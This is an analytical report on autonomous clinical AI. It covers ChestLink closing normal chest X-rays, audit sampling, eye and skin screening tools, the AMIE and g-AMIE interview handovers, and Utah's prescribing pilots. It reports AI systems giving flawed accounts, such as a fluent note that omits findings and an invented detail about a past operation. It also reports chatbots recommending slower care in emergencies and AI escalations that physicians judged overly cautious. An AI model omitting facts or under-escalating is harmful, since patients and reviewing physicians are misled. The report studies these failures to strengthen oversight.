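Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Chest X-rays with No Significant Findings*, ran ChestLink on 9,579 past X-rays of primary care patients in Oulu, Finland. One of the researchers worked for Oxipit. The software correctly closed 1,692 X-rays, or 36.4% of the normal ones. It also closed nine abnormal X-rays. Four showed a slightly enlarged heart, four a slight clouding of the lung that might have been mild pneumonia, and one a little fluid around the lung. None needed urgent treatment.

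Two other studies compared ChestLink with hospital radiologists. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested it on 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, with three chest radiologists deciding what each image showed. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British study of 82,761 X-rays, which relied on the original clinical reports instead. The table shows errors as a share of closed X-rays.

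| Study | Share of all X-rays closed | Closed X-rays with any abnormality | Closed X-rays with a serious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oulu, primary care | 18% | 9 of 1,701 (0.5%) | None |
| Denmark, hospitals | 9% | 10 of 130 (7.7%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| Britain, hospitals and outpatients | 12% | 426 of 9,821 (4.3%) | 15 (0.15%) |

In the Danish study, ChestLink closed 130 X-rays, of which 10, or one in 13, were abnormal. The result is usually quoted as a sensitivity of 99.1%, which sounds much safer. That figure is also correct, since the software missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, but most of those 1,100 were never likely to be closed. For a patient who has just received an all-clear, the relevant figure is one in 13, because it measures how often an all-clear is wrong.

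Much of the difference between the studies comes from what they counted as normal. In Oulu, the original radiologist had reported something on 156 of the X-rays that ChestLink closed. Two radiologists reviewed these findings and dismissed 147 as insignificant, including healed rib fractures and thickening of the lung's lining. Without that review, the error rate would have been about 9%. The dismissals seem reasonable for primary care, where the aim is to rule out treatable disease, but no CT scans or follow-up confirmed them. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out that the profession has no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, and they want one before hospitals start using such software.

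In the Danish study, radiologists' reports missed 39 of 597 critically abnormal X-rays, while ChestLink wrongly closed one of 617. This doesn't show that ChestLink reads X-rays better, because it avoided misses partly by declining to clear 72% of the normal X-rays, which a radiologist cannot do. Having ChestLink close the easy cases would not have prevented the radiologists' errors, because they would still have read nearly all of the images they got wrong.

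Other software gives similar results. *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* tested a different AI on 14,057 outpatient X-rays. The AI correctly closed 20.6% of them and missed significant findings in 0.06% of all cases, which is about eight patients, or nearly three per 1,000 closed X-rays. None of the missed findings were critical.

### Closing more cases

A hospital could close more X-rays by lowering the confidence threshold for the AI. Plesner's team measured this trade-off in a second study, which used another company's software and included 1,961 patients. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the results at three thresholds. The patient numbers below are calculated from its percentages.

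| Abnormal X-rays missed | Normal X-rays closed | Extra normal X-rays closed per extra miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (about 1) | 24.5% (179) | – |
| 1% (about 12) | 47.1% (344) | 15 |
| 2% (about 25) | 52.7% (385) | 3 |

The first step down nearly doubles the number of closed cases. The second adds another 41 but also about 12 more misses, which looks like a poor trade-off at any hospital.

The AI's misses also tended to be more serious than the radiologists'. HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest X-ray* reports that when the researchers set the AI to miss as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists had, its rate of critical misses was 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists. A finding was critical if it would make a radiologist phone the referring doctor, check that someone had already acted on it, or call for follow-up imaging.

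In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner explains that radiologists, unlike the AI, interpret an image in light of the patient's situation. One 67-year-old woman had a tumour that looked like a harmless plaque on the lung's lining. The radiologist sent her for a CT scan. The AI would have cleared her, but only at the loosest of the three thresholds. Plesner concludes that an AI that closes cases alone must be more sensitive than a radiologist just to maintain the current quality of care.

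### Where clinics use it in 2026

ChestLink's clearest success is in health checks for people who feel well. Oxipit's *Embracing AI for efficient chest X-ray reporting and quality assurance* describes a large public clinic in Vilnius where ChestLink closes about 80% of X-rays taken for occupational checks, so the examining doctor can proceed at once. Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* describes a similar service in Kaunas for job applicants, drivers and travellers.

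The share is much higher than in the hospital studies because so few of these people are ill. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the proportion of chest X-rays with an abnormality at 1% to 20%, compared with 72% in the Danish hospitals. The 80% figure may also be partly because young, healthy lungs have fewer old scars that could look suspicious.

Even in Vilnius, reimbursement rules still require a radiologist to sign every report, so the AI is not yet formally autonomous, although its decision determines what happens to the patient. The clinic says it has not yet formally measured the benefits, and its account does not include the number of wrong all-clears.

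Elsewhere, adoption has been slower. In Norway, Oxipit (2025) announced a pilot at Vestre Viken in which ChestLink drafts normal reports and radiologists review them. The later goal is to use ChestLink without that review. Nash and colleagues say that UK radiation rules forbid reporting without a human signatory. The imaging company Sectra bought Oxipit in April 2026, and in November Sectra (2026) said that clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was "being planned for selected applications".

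### Who would notice a wrong all-clear

A radiologist's colleagues may correct a misread X-ray when they open it later, but they might never open one that AI has closed. The person most likely to discover a mistake by the AI is therefore the family doctor, when the patient fails to get better.

That can take a long time. *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes* followed 2,129 people in Leeds who were diagnosed with lung cancer between 2008 and 2015 after an X-ray requested by their GP. In 376 of them (17.7%), the first X-ray had come back negative. Half of these patients waited more than 204 days from that X-ray to their diagnosis, compared with 43 days when the X-ray was positive. These were ordinary readings without autonomous AI. (The patients with negative X-rays were no more likely to have advanced cancer at diagnosis, perhaps because their tumours were smaller or slower to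 begin with.)

Unlike those patients, someone who has an X-ray for a driving certificate has no symptoms and no GP, so a missed tumour could stay hidden until it causes symptoms or until the next check. Errors are hardest to notice in this setting, which is also where AI can close the most cases.

### Auditing closed cases

Hospitals normally find reading errors through discrepancy audits, which compare one reader's report with another's. Nash and colleagues note that these stop working when no radiologist has read the image, and suggest sending radiologists a random selection of the closed X-rays. The number of errors that such an audit should find is:

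expected finds = closed cases × share audited × rate of serious misses × share of misses the auditor recognises

Suppose a hospital group uses AI to close 100,000 X-rays without a clinician, and one in 1,000 has a serious abnormality that the AI missed. An auditor who reads 1% of them, or 1,000 X-rays, should find only one of the 100 misses, even if they recognise every abnormality they see.

One is only an average. The table shows what the same audit would find at different rates of serious misses.

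| Serious misses per 1,000 closed | Misses in 100,000 | Expected finds in the audit | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 200 | 2 | 14% |
| 5 | 500 | 5 | Under 1% |

An audit of this size would reveal a collapse in the software's accuracy, but it could easily miss a doubling of the error rate from one to two per 1,000, which would give another 100 patients a false all-clear. Auditing about 9,000 X-rays would detect that doubling four times out of five, with a false alarm one time in 20, and would still spare radiologists 91% of the reading.

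Smaller hospitals cannot reliably measure the AI's miss rate alone. The British study found 15 clinically significant misses among 9,821 closed X-rays, or 1.5 per 1,000, because researchers compared every X-ray with a clinician's report. A 1% audit would have covered 98 X-rays and had about an 86% chance of finding none of the misses.

Auditors will also miss some errors, especially if they know that the AI has already labelled every image normal. Mixing the audited X-rays unmarked into the ordinary worklist should help. Checking every X-ray can take a lot of sifting. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 X-rays with the radiologists' reports and found 5,289 disagreements, of which the radiologists finally accepted 35 as clinically relevant misses, mostly lung nodules.

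A hospital may find more serious misses with the same number of readings by auditing more of the closed X-rays nearest the threshold. If the nearest tenth contained half of the serious misses, an audit of 1,000 of them would be expected to find five, compared with one in a random sample of the same size. It would find none of the errors that the AI made with great confidence, so some X-rays must still be chosen at random. Hospitals could also search their records for anyone diagnosed with lung cancer within a year or two of an AI all-clear. This would cover all 100,000 patients with little extra reading, but the Leeds figures suggest that the warning would often come more than six months late.

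Leaving manufacturers to monitor their own products after sale looks unwise. Fergus Gleeson, an Oxford radiologist quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?*, says such monitoring has not worked well.

### Eyes and skin

LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, is software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software's result determines whether the patient returns in a year or is referred to an eye specialist. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, staff retake them, and if that fails, the patient sees a specialist.

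The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 after a trial with 900 patients in primary care. It correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and 89.5% of those without, so about 43 in every 1,000 all-clears were wrong. This is far worse than ChestLink's record on chest X-rays in Oulu, but retinopathy usually develops slowly and the patient is due another test in 12 months, which could catch a missed case. Patients whose chest X-rays are reported as normal usually have no repeat test scheduled.

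The handover from AI to clinician is a weak point. In ACCESS, a randomised trial published in 2024, young people with diabetes either had an AI eye exam during a clinic visit or received a referral to an eye doctor. All 81 in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 22% of those referred. The AI correctly passed on the 25 patients with abnormal results, but only 16 of them went on to see an eye specialist.

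DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions in patients whom a GP has urgently referred for suspected skin cancer. It can discharge patients with harmless-looking lesions and sends the others to a dermatologist. At first, NHS hospitals had a dermatologist check the lesions that DERM classed as harmless, but some have since dropped this check. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, supported DERM's use for three years while hospitals gather more evidence, including on its accuracy on black and brown skin. Dropping the dermatologist's check makes that evidence harder to gather, because nobody then checks the discharged patients unless they come back.

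| | ChestLink | LumineticsCore | DERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI passes on | Any suspected abnormality or unsuitable image | More than mild retinopathy, or unusable photographs | Any lesion not classed as harmless |
| Who receives them | Radiologist | Eye specialist | Dermatologist |
| How soon | When the radiologist reaches them on the worklist | When the patient books and attends | Within the NHS's 28-day target for a cancer answer |
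| Who might notice a wrong all-clear | GP, if symptoms persist | Staff at next year's eye test | Patient or GP, if the lesion changes |

With ChestLink, the image reaches the radiologist without the patient doing anything. This is safer than a referral that depends on the patient turning up, though the radiologist's report can still be slow. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report.

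### Separate roles or AI teammates

Rajpurkar and Topol see closing normal cases as part of a wider reorganisation. They argue that giving radiologists AI advice has produced less benefit than expected because, as Rajpurkar puts it in RSNA's account, "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." They propose separating the roles. A hospital could allocate whole cases to either the AI or the radiologist, have the AI prepare the patient's background before the radiologist reads the image, or have the radiologist read first and the AI draft the report. They want pilot programmes to test each arrangement, and independent certification of how the AI works in practice.

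Bagci (2026), in *Beyond autonomy*, takes the opposing view, though without mentioning their editorial. Bagci argues that medicine needs AI teammates that support clinicians, because autonomous systems handle narrow tasks well but struggle with context and cannot take responsibility. Bagci's evidence includes a Stanford experiment in which researchers built a diagnostic system from the best available AI agent for each step. It reached the right diagnosis 67.7% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a system whose parts were individually weaker but worked together better.

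That experiment involved no clinicians, so it provides little evidence about whether a human teammate would help. It does suggest that performance can be lost wherever one part of a system passes work to another, which is a risk when roles are separated. In another of Bagci's examples, skilled clinicians' accuracy fell by almost half with AI support because they gave up correct judgments when the AI disagreed. That result points towards separating roles, and it is the problem Rajpurkar and Topol hope to avoid. Bagci's best results for teamwork come from software that writes up consultations, which saves doctors time but does not test shared diagnosis.

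The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Bagci accepts autonomy for low-risk, high-volume tasks, such as reading normal chest X-rays, while Rajpurkar and Topol reject complete automation. ChestLink combines both approaches. Radiologists see its marks on every X-ray it does not close, so automation bias is still possible in most of the caseload.

In 2026, Mitchell Katz, head of New York's public hospital system, proposed that AI read images such as mammograms first and that radiologists see only those it flags as abnormal (Futurism, *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*). Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death".

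The risk of missing cancers depends heavily on the score below which the AI can close a case. In the Swedish MASAI trial, letting the AI close mammograms with risk scores of 1 to 7 would have saved 30,464 readings and missed at least six cancers. Letting it close all mammograms with scores below 10 would have missed at least 36.

A correct "normal" result can still mislead if the next doctor reads too much into it. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even when the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who has read the referral can recommend the scan in the report, but an AI that has seen only the image has no basis for doing so. The GP therefore has to know that "normal" refers only to the X-ray. In the workflow Nash and colleagues propose, the GP could also ask a radiologist to look at any X-ray the AI has closed.

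## AI that interviews patients and hands over to a physician

An AI that interviews patients hands over a history, a proposed diagnosis and a plan, which is far more than a "normal" X-ray result. The physician who receives them has often not yet spoken to the patient about the problem. The best-studied example is AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a medical chatbot built on Google's Gemini models. Google still describes AMIE as a research system.

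### From interview to approved message

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of AMIE that interviews patients by text but gives no individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to that patient. The physician reviews the case afterwards, so the interview can start before a physician is available.

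g-AMIE first takes a broad history. Once it has enough information for a list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions to tell them apart. It then summarises the patient's answers, asks for corrections and explains that a physician will see the conversation. A second program checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities.

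A third program then writes a note in the standard SOAP format: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (measurements and test results), Assessment (the likely diagnoses) and Plan. It also drafts a message giving the patient the diagnosis and next steps.

The physician works in an interface called the clinician cockpit, which shows the transcript, the note and the draft message. They can edit the note and the message, then send the message or request a follow-up consultation. The physician must approve any diagnosis or plan before the patient receives it, and is accountable for it.

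### Sixty simulated cases

Vedadi and colleagues tested this process in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. The actors played each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (US clinicians who diagnose and treat patients, often with some physician oversight). Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to type, withhold advice and write a note. More experienced physicians reviewed every case without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate panel of physicians judged the results.

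| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning-sign questions covered | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Recommended next steps included in the plan | 39% | 34% | 33% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |

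The study design favours g-AMIE because the clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, and physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses as they go. The automatic grader that produced the figures for diagnoses and next steps also runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model as g-AMIE. The physician panel preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses too, so its lead is probably real, but its size is less certain. Google funded the study and employed all the researchers. Even g-AMIE's plans included fewer than half of the recommended next steps.

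Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study. The reviewers asked for a follow-up consultation in four of the 60 cases. If each of those took as long as a full consultation, the saving in physician time would fall from about 40% to about 33%. The saving could be even smaller in a clinic, where doctors talk to patients instead of typing.

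The physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in four cases, worsened it in 13 and made no difference in 43. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in 20, so the harm is uncertain, but there is no sign of a benefit to diagnosis. In the plans, the edits tended to make the choice of tests worse and the follow-up arrangements better.

The same reviewers improved the diagnosis in 12 of the early-career physicians' cases and in 10 of the cases handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. This fits the net-gain formula, because g-AMIE's diagnoses were better before review. However, the ratings may not reflect the full value of review, because the reviewers also corrected invented details and added advice about when to seek urgent help. These changes may matter more to a patient than the order of a list of diagnoses.

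### Real patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments described their symptoms to it by text, up to five days before the visit. This version told patients about possible diagnoses, as topics to discuss with their doctor, so they saw the AI's suggestions before their doctor had approved them.

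A supervising physician watched every conversation live. The supervisor had to stop it if someone was at immediate risk of harm, if the AI was causing the patient serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

No supervisor stopped any of the 100 conversations, but with a sample this small, the true rate of safety stops could be as high as about 3%. Supervisors stepped in with remarks three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which covers the version published in *The Lancet* in October 2026, reports one hallucination and five clinical clarifications.

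The study did not test urgent escalation. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, the researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints, and no patient went on to emergency care. Deployed systems, such as those in Utah's pilots, are a better source of evidence on how often an AI escalates.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, and its first choice was right in 55. The handover worked less well. Research staff emailed the transcript and summary to the physicians, who returned surveys for 60 visits. In 16 of those, the physician had not been able to read the material beforehand, so physicians are known to have read it for only 44 of the 98 cases. When a resident (a doctor in training) saw the patient, the email went to the resident, not the senior physician overseeing the plan.

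Physicians who read the material found it helpful in three-quarters of cases and thought it had changed what they did in 57%. TechTarget mentions a patient who seemed more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possibility. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients were better off. A nationwide randomised study with the healthcare provider Included Health is under way, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

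### What the physician needs to know

A good handover gives physicians the information they need to make their decisions. They need to know why the case was handed over, so they can tell whether to approve a plan, answer a question or take over an emergency. They need to know how urgent the case is to decide when to open it. They also need the main findings for and against the proposed diagnosis, so they can check it without repeating the interview. These findings should be brief, because reviewers in the g-AMIE study often cut the system's long justifications.

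The physician also needs a list of what the AI did not ask and what nobody has examined. For example, an AI cannot listen to a patient's chest in a text interview, and the patient may not have a blood pressure monitor at home.

The AI's confidence is useful only if it is related to accuracy. In Boston, AMIE became more confident as the conversation went on, whether or not its diagnosis was right, and its confidence did not predict its accuracy. A note marked "90% confident" could therefore mislead the physician. It would be better to give the system's track record with similar patients, or to state that none exists.

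Finally, the handover has to name the person who is now responsible and record that they have accepted the case.

### Comparison with I-PASS

Hospital doctors hand over patients at every change of shift, and I-PASS is a well-known format for these handovers. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning (what might go wrong and what to do about it), and synthesis by receiver (the incoming doctor repeats the main points back).

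*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) studied a handover programme introduced among residents at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions and cases of preventable harm from 4.7 to 3.3, while handovers took no longer. Because this was a before-and-after comparison and the programme included training and observation, the handover format may not account for the whole improvement.

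| What an AI handover needs | Closest part of I-PASS | g-AMIE's cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the handover | Action list | Always a request for sign-off |
| Urgency | Illness severity | No separate field |
| Findings for and against | Patient summary | Assessment, with reasons |
| What nobody asked or examined | None | "N/A" in empty fields |
| AI's confidence or track record | None | Ranked diagnoses only |
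| Person now responsible | Synthesis by receiver | Physician who signs off |

I-PASS has no separate section for examinations that nobody has done, perhaps because the outgoing doctor has usually examined the patient or can look up who did. An AI handover cannot rely on either. I-PASS handles the transfer itself better than the cockpit does, because the receiving doctor has to show that they have understood. In the cockpit, a case has no confirmed owner until a physician acts on it.

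### Two notes about one patient

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells an AI interview system that he has had chest tightness for two days. It comes on when he climbs stairs and sometimes after meals. This morning it lasted 20 minutes while he was sitting down. He smokes and takes medicine for acid reflux. A poor note might read:

> A 58-year-old man with known reflux has had intermittent chest discomfort for two days, sometimes after meals. This is most consistent with reflux. Musculoskeletal pain and angina are less likely. The plan is to increase his reflux medicine, have him avoid late meals, consider a heart tracing, and review him in two weeks.

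A good one might read:

> This is an emergency. The AI stopped the interview at 10:42 because the patient reported chest pain at rest today, which is on the emergency list. It told him to call an ambulance, and he has not confirmed that he has called. He has had tightness on stairs for two days and for 20 minutes at rest this morning, and he smokes, all of which point to a heart problem. The tightness sometimes follows meals and he has known reflux, but neither rules out a heart problem. The AI did not ask about spread to the arm or jaw, sweating or family history, and no heart tracing, blood pressure reading or blood tests have been done. The AI's assessment is a possible heart attack or unstable angina, but it has no track record for chest pain. Dr Osei, the duty doctor, accepted responsibility at 10:44 and is phoning the patient.

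The poor note leaves out the stairs, the smoking and the pain at rest, the facts that make this an emergency. A busy physician could still easily approve it, because every finding in it is true and it reads smoothly.

### What a fluent summary can hide

A similar omission occurred in the g-AMIE study. One note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, which points to an inflamed gallbladder, and so listed that diagnosis as less likely.

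The panel rated g-AMIE's notes very highly for readability and accuracy, with under 1% of ratings negative, but gave them lower marks for completeness. Clinicians' notes also left things out, and were less complete than g-AMIE's overall. It seems plausible that a reviewer would be less likely to question a polished AI note than a clinician's rough one, but the study did not test this.

If a physician has time to read the transcript alongside the note, it helps them find anything the patient mentioned that the note left out. The transcript helps less with questions the AI never asked. g-AMIE did not cover 36% of the warning-sign questions, though even a good clinician would not ask them all. Its note-writing program enters "N/A" wherever the transcript has no information, so the physician cannot tell from the note whether the AI failed to ask or the patient did not know.

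The study's grading software compares each transcript with a list of warning signs and records whether the interviewer asked directly about each one. A clinic could run a similar check after every interview, using a list for each common complaint, and show the unasked questions at the top of the note. Researchers could test whether this helps by removing an important symptom from some notes and counting how often physicians notice the omission, with and without the unasked questions shown.

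### Planned sign-off and urgent escalation

g-AMIE's cockpit is designed for planned sign-off, which can wait. If the physician is a few hours late with a routine case, the patient simply hears nothing for a while. In an emergency, the same silence could be fatal. A routine plan should therefore stay on hold until a physician approves it, whereas an emergency instruction should go to the patient at once.

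g-AMIE's guardrail, read literally, would forbid telling a particular patient to go to hospital, because that is individual advice. Hospitals could make an exception for fixed instructions that physicians have approved in advance, such as telling anyone with chest pain at rest to call an ambulance. Physicians who used the cockpit asked for more ways to act, including phoning the patient and calling an ambulance.

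None of this helps if the AI fails to recognise the emergency. In the g-AMIE study, the AI and both groups of clinicians sometimes failed to escalate cases that needed it. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, on 60 written cases, each presented in 16 variations. The chatbot recommended slower care than necessary in 51.6% of the emergencies, according to Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room*.

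Newer systems may still have this weakness. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reports that experienced physicians were better than Google's 2026 system at identifying critical warning signs in simulated video consultations. g-AMIE did lead on warning-sign questions, but the clinicians it was compared with were working in an unfamiliar text format, and asking about a symptom is easier than recognising its importance.

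*AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) proposes that clinical AI should monitor its own uncertainty, among other things, and call a human when something looks wrong. The design is untested, and the Boston results suggest that uncertainty alone would be a poor trigger for calling one. A fixed list of warning signs would be cruder and cause more false alarms, but it would still work when the AI was confidently wrong, provided the patient mentioned the symptom or the AI asked about it.

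### When nobody answers

Every escalation needs a time limit and a next person to contact. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, whose replies a general practitioner must rate within 15 minutes. That limit would suit many routine questions but not chest pain at rest. The times below are illustrative, and each clinic would have to set its own.

| Situation | What happens next |
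|---|---|
| Emergency, no doctor accepts within 2 minutes | Alert goes to a second doctor, and a staff member phones the patient |
| Same-day problem, no doctor accepts within an hour | Case moves to another named doctor |
| Routine plan, no sign-off within one working day | Patient hears about the delay and gets a number to call, and a manager reassigns the case |
| AI fails during the interview | Patient sees a phone number at once, and staff receive the partial transcript, marked incomplete |

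A named duty doctor should remain responsible for a case until someone accepts it. Otherwise, if an alert goes to five people, all five may ignore it because each assumes that another has answered.

System failures are common enough to plan for. In Boston, they ended five of the 114 sessions that patients started, or about 4%. An unfinished interview is risky if the software still produces a note that looks complete, because the patient may not yet have mentioned the most important symptom.

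A second doctor is a good backup only if the same problem is unlikely to make both doctors unavailable. If each independently misses one alert in ten, both will miss one in 100, but if the clinic's network goes down, both will miss every alert. Patients therefore need emergency instructions on their screen from the start of the interview that still work when the AI and the clinic are both offline.

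## Utah's staged withdrawal of physician review

When g-AMIE interviews a patient, a physician must approve the diagnosis and plan before the patient receives them. Utah is testing whether companies can phase that approval out. In two state pilots, physicians first approve every AI decision before it takes effect, then review every decision after it takes effect, and finally review only a sample. Nolla Health's app assesses acne and issues a first prescription. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Renewing a prescription is not strictly diagnosis, but the state has published figures on how often physicians disagreed with Doctronic's system.

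Both companies operate in Utah's AI sandbox. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, the state can relax a specific rule for a company for up to 12 months, extend that period twice, and end the agreement at any time. The main rule at issue is that only licensed professionals may prescribe.

### Acne prescriptions from a face scan

Nolla's pilot opened on 5 October 2026 to adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne. As HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes it, patients scan their face and fill in their medical history. The software scores the acne from clear to severe, uses the score and the history to pick one of eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It cannot prescribe pills. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds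 that patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system are not eligible.

If the AI's confidence is too low to recommend a treatment, it refers the patient to a physician. Patients also check in weekly, and those who are not improving move to one of Nolla's clinicians, according to the company's medical adviser in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

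Press accounts of the three stages differ. HealthDay reports that a physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after the AI issues them. A physician then checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. 890 KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, which cites the signed agreement, also reports monthly checks. It adds that the first stage lasts four weeks, covers at least 100 patients and requires two physicians to approve every prescription.

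The intervals matter because a later review cannot stop a patient from starting the wrong treatment. With weekly reviews, someone could use an unsuitable cream for a week before a physician saw the case. In the last stage, physicians may never see as many as nine in ten prescriptions, although each one still carries a clinician's name.

Acne is a cautious place to start because the most likely side effects of these creams are redness, dryness and peeling. Neither Nolla nor the state appears to have published results from the pilot yet.

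### Renewing prescriptions for long-term conditions

Doctronic's pilot has been running since January 2026 and covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against pharmacy records, then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

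The AI escalates a renewal to a physician if the case is complex, the information conflicts, or the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point. Every renewal includes a notice to the pharmacist that it came from an AI.

A third pilot, run by a company called Legion, covers renewals of psychiatric drugs and makes a useful comparison.

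| | Nolla | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each case before release | First 100 patients | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
| Physician reviews each case afterwards | Next 400 patients | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Physician checks a sample | At least 10%, monthly | 5% to 10%, monthly | Random sample, monthly |

Doctronic must measure how often physicians agree with its AI, but its agreement with the state sets no minimum rate for moving to the next stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does set such minimums for Legion, requiring physicians to agree with the company's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

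### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026, Utah published figures for Doctronic's first five months. The table shows the percentages from Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* as cases per 100 requests.

| Outcome | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **72** |
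| First physician agreed | 66 |
| First physician wanted more information, second approved | 4 |
| Neither physician approved | 2 |
| **AI escalated to a physician** | **28** |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 19 |
| Physician thought it overly cautious | 9 |

Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious. An unnecessary escalation takes up a physician's time and may delay the patient's medicine, but an unsafe renewal can injure someone, so erring towards escalation makes sense for a new system. The state made the same point in its data sheet, adding that "we aren't rushing" to reduce the caution.

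The figures also include a more favorable rate of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. When the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, a second physician reviewed the case and usually thought the renewal could go ahead. Because the second physicians saw only renewals that the first had questioned, their review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

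If the second physicians had reviewed every renewal, they might also have questioned nine in 100. Three of those would be the ones that both physicians questioned, and the other six would come from the 91 that the first physician had approved. Only 85% of renewals would then have had both physicians' approval. The true figure could be higher or lower, but 91% is a fairer summary of the results than 97%.

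Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, and the published accounts mention a small sample without giving its size. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first stage, possibly because it had not yet reached 250 patients or because the first stage is longer than the agreement suggests. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says that physicians must check the first 250 renewals of each class of drug, which would take far longer.

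If the figures covered 250 requests, about 180 would be recommended renewals, and the 95% confidence interval for the 91% would run from about 86% to 95%.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. When its AI and physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the state thinks harm to ordinary users is unlikely.

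### What 100 patients can show

A clean safety record in a small group rules out only fairly high rates of harm. If p is the true rate of serious events, then:

chance of seeing none in n patients = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate of serious events is 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 patients is about 5%. So a first stage without a serious event is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to 0.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 patients without a serious event.

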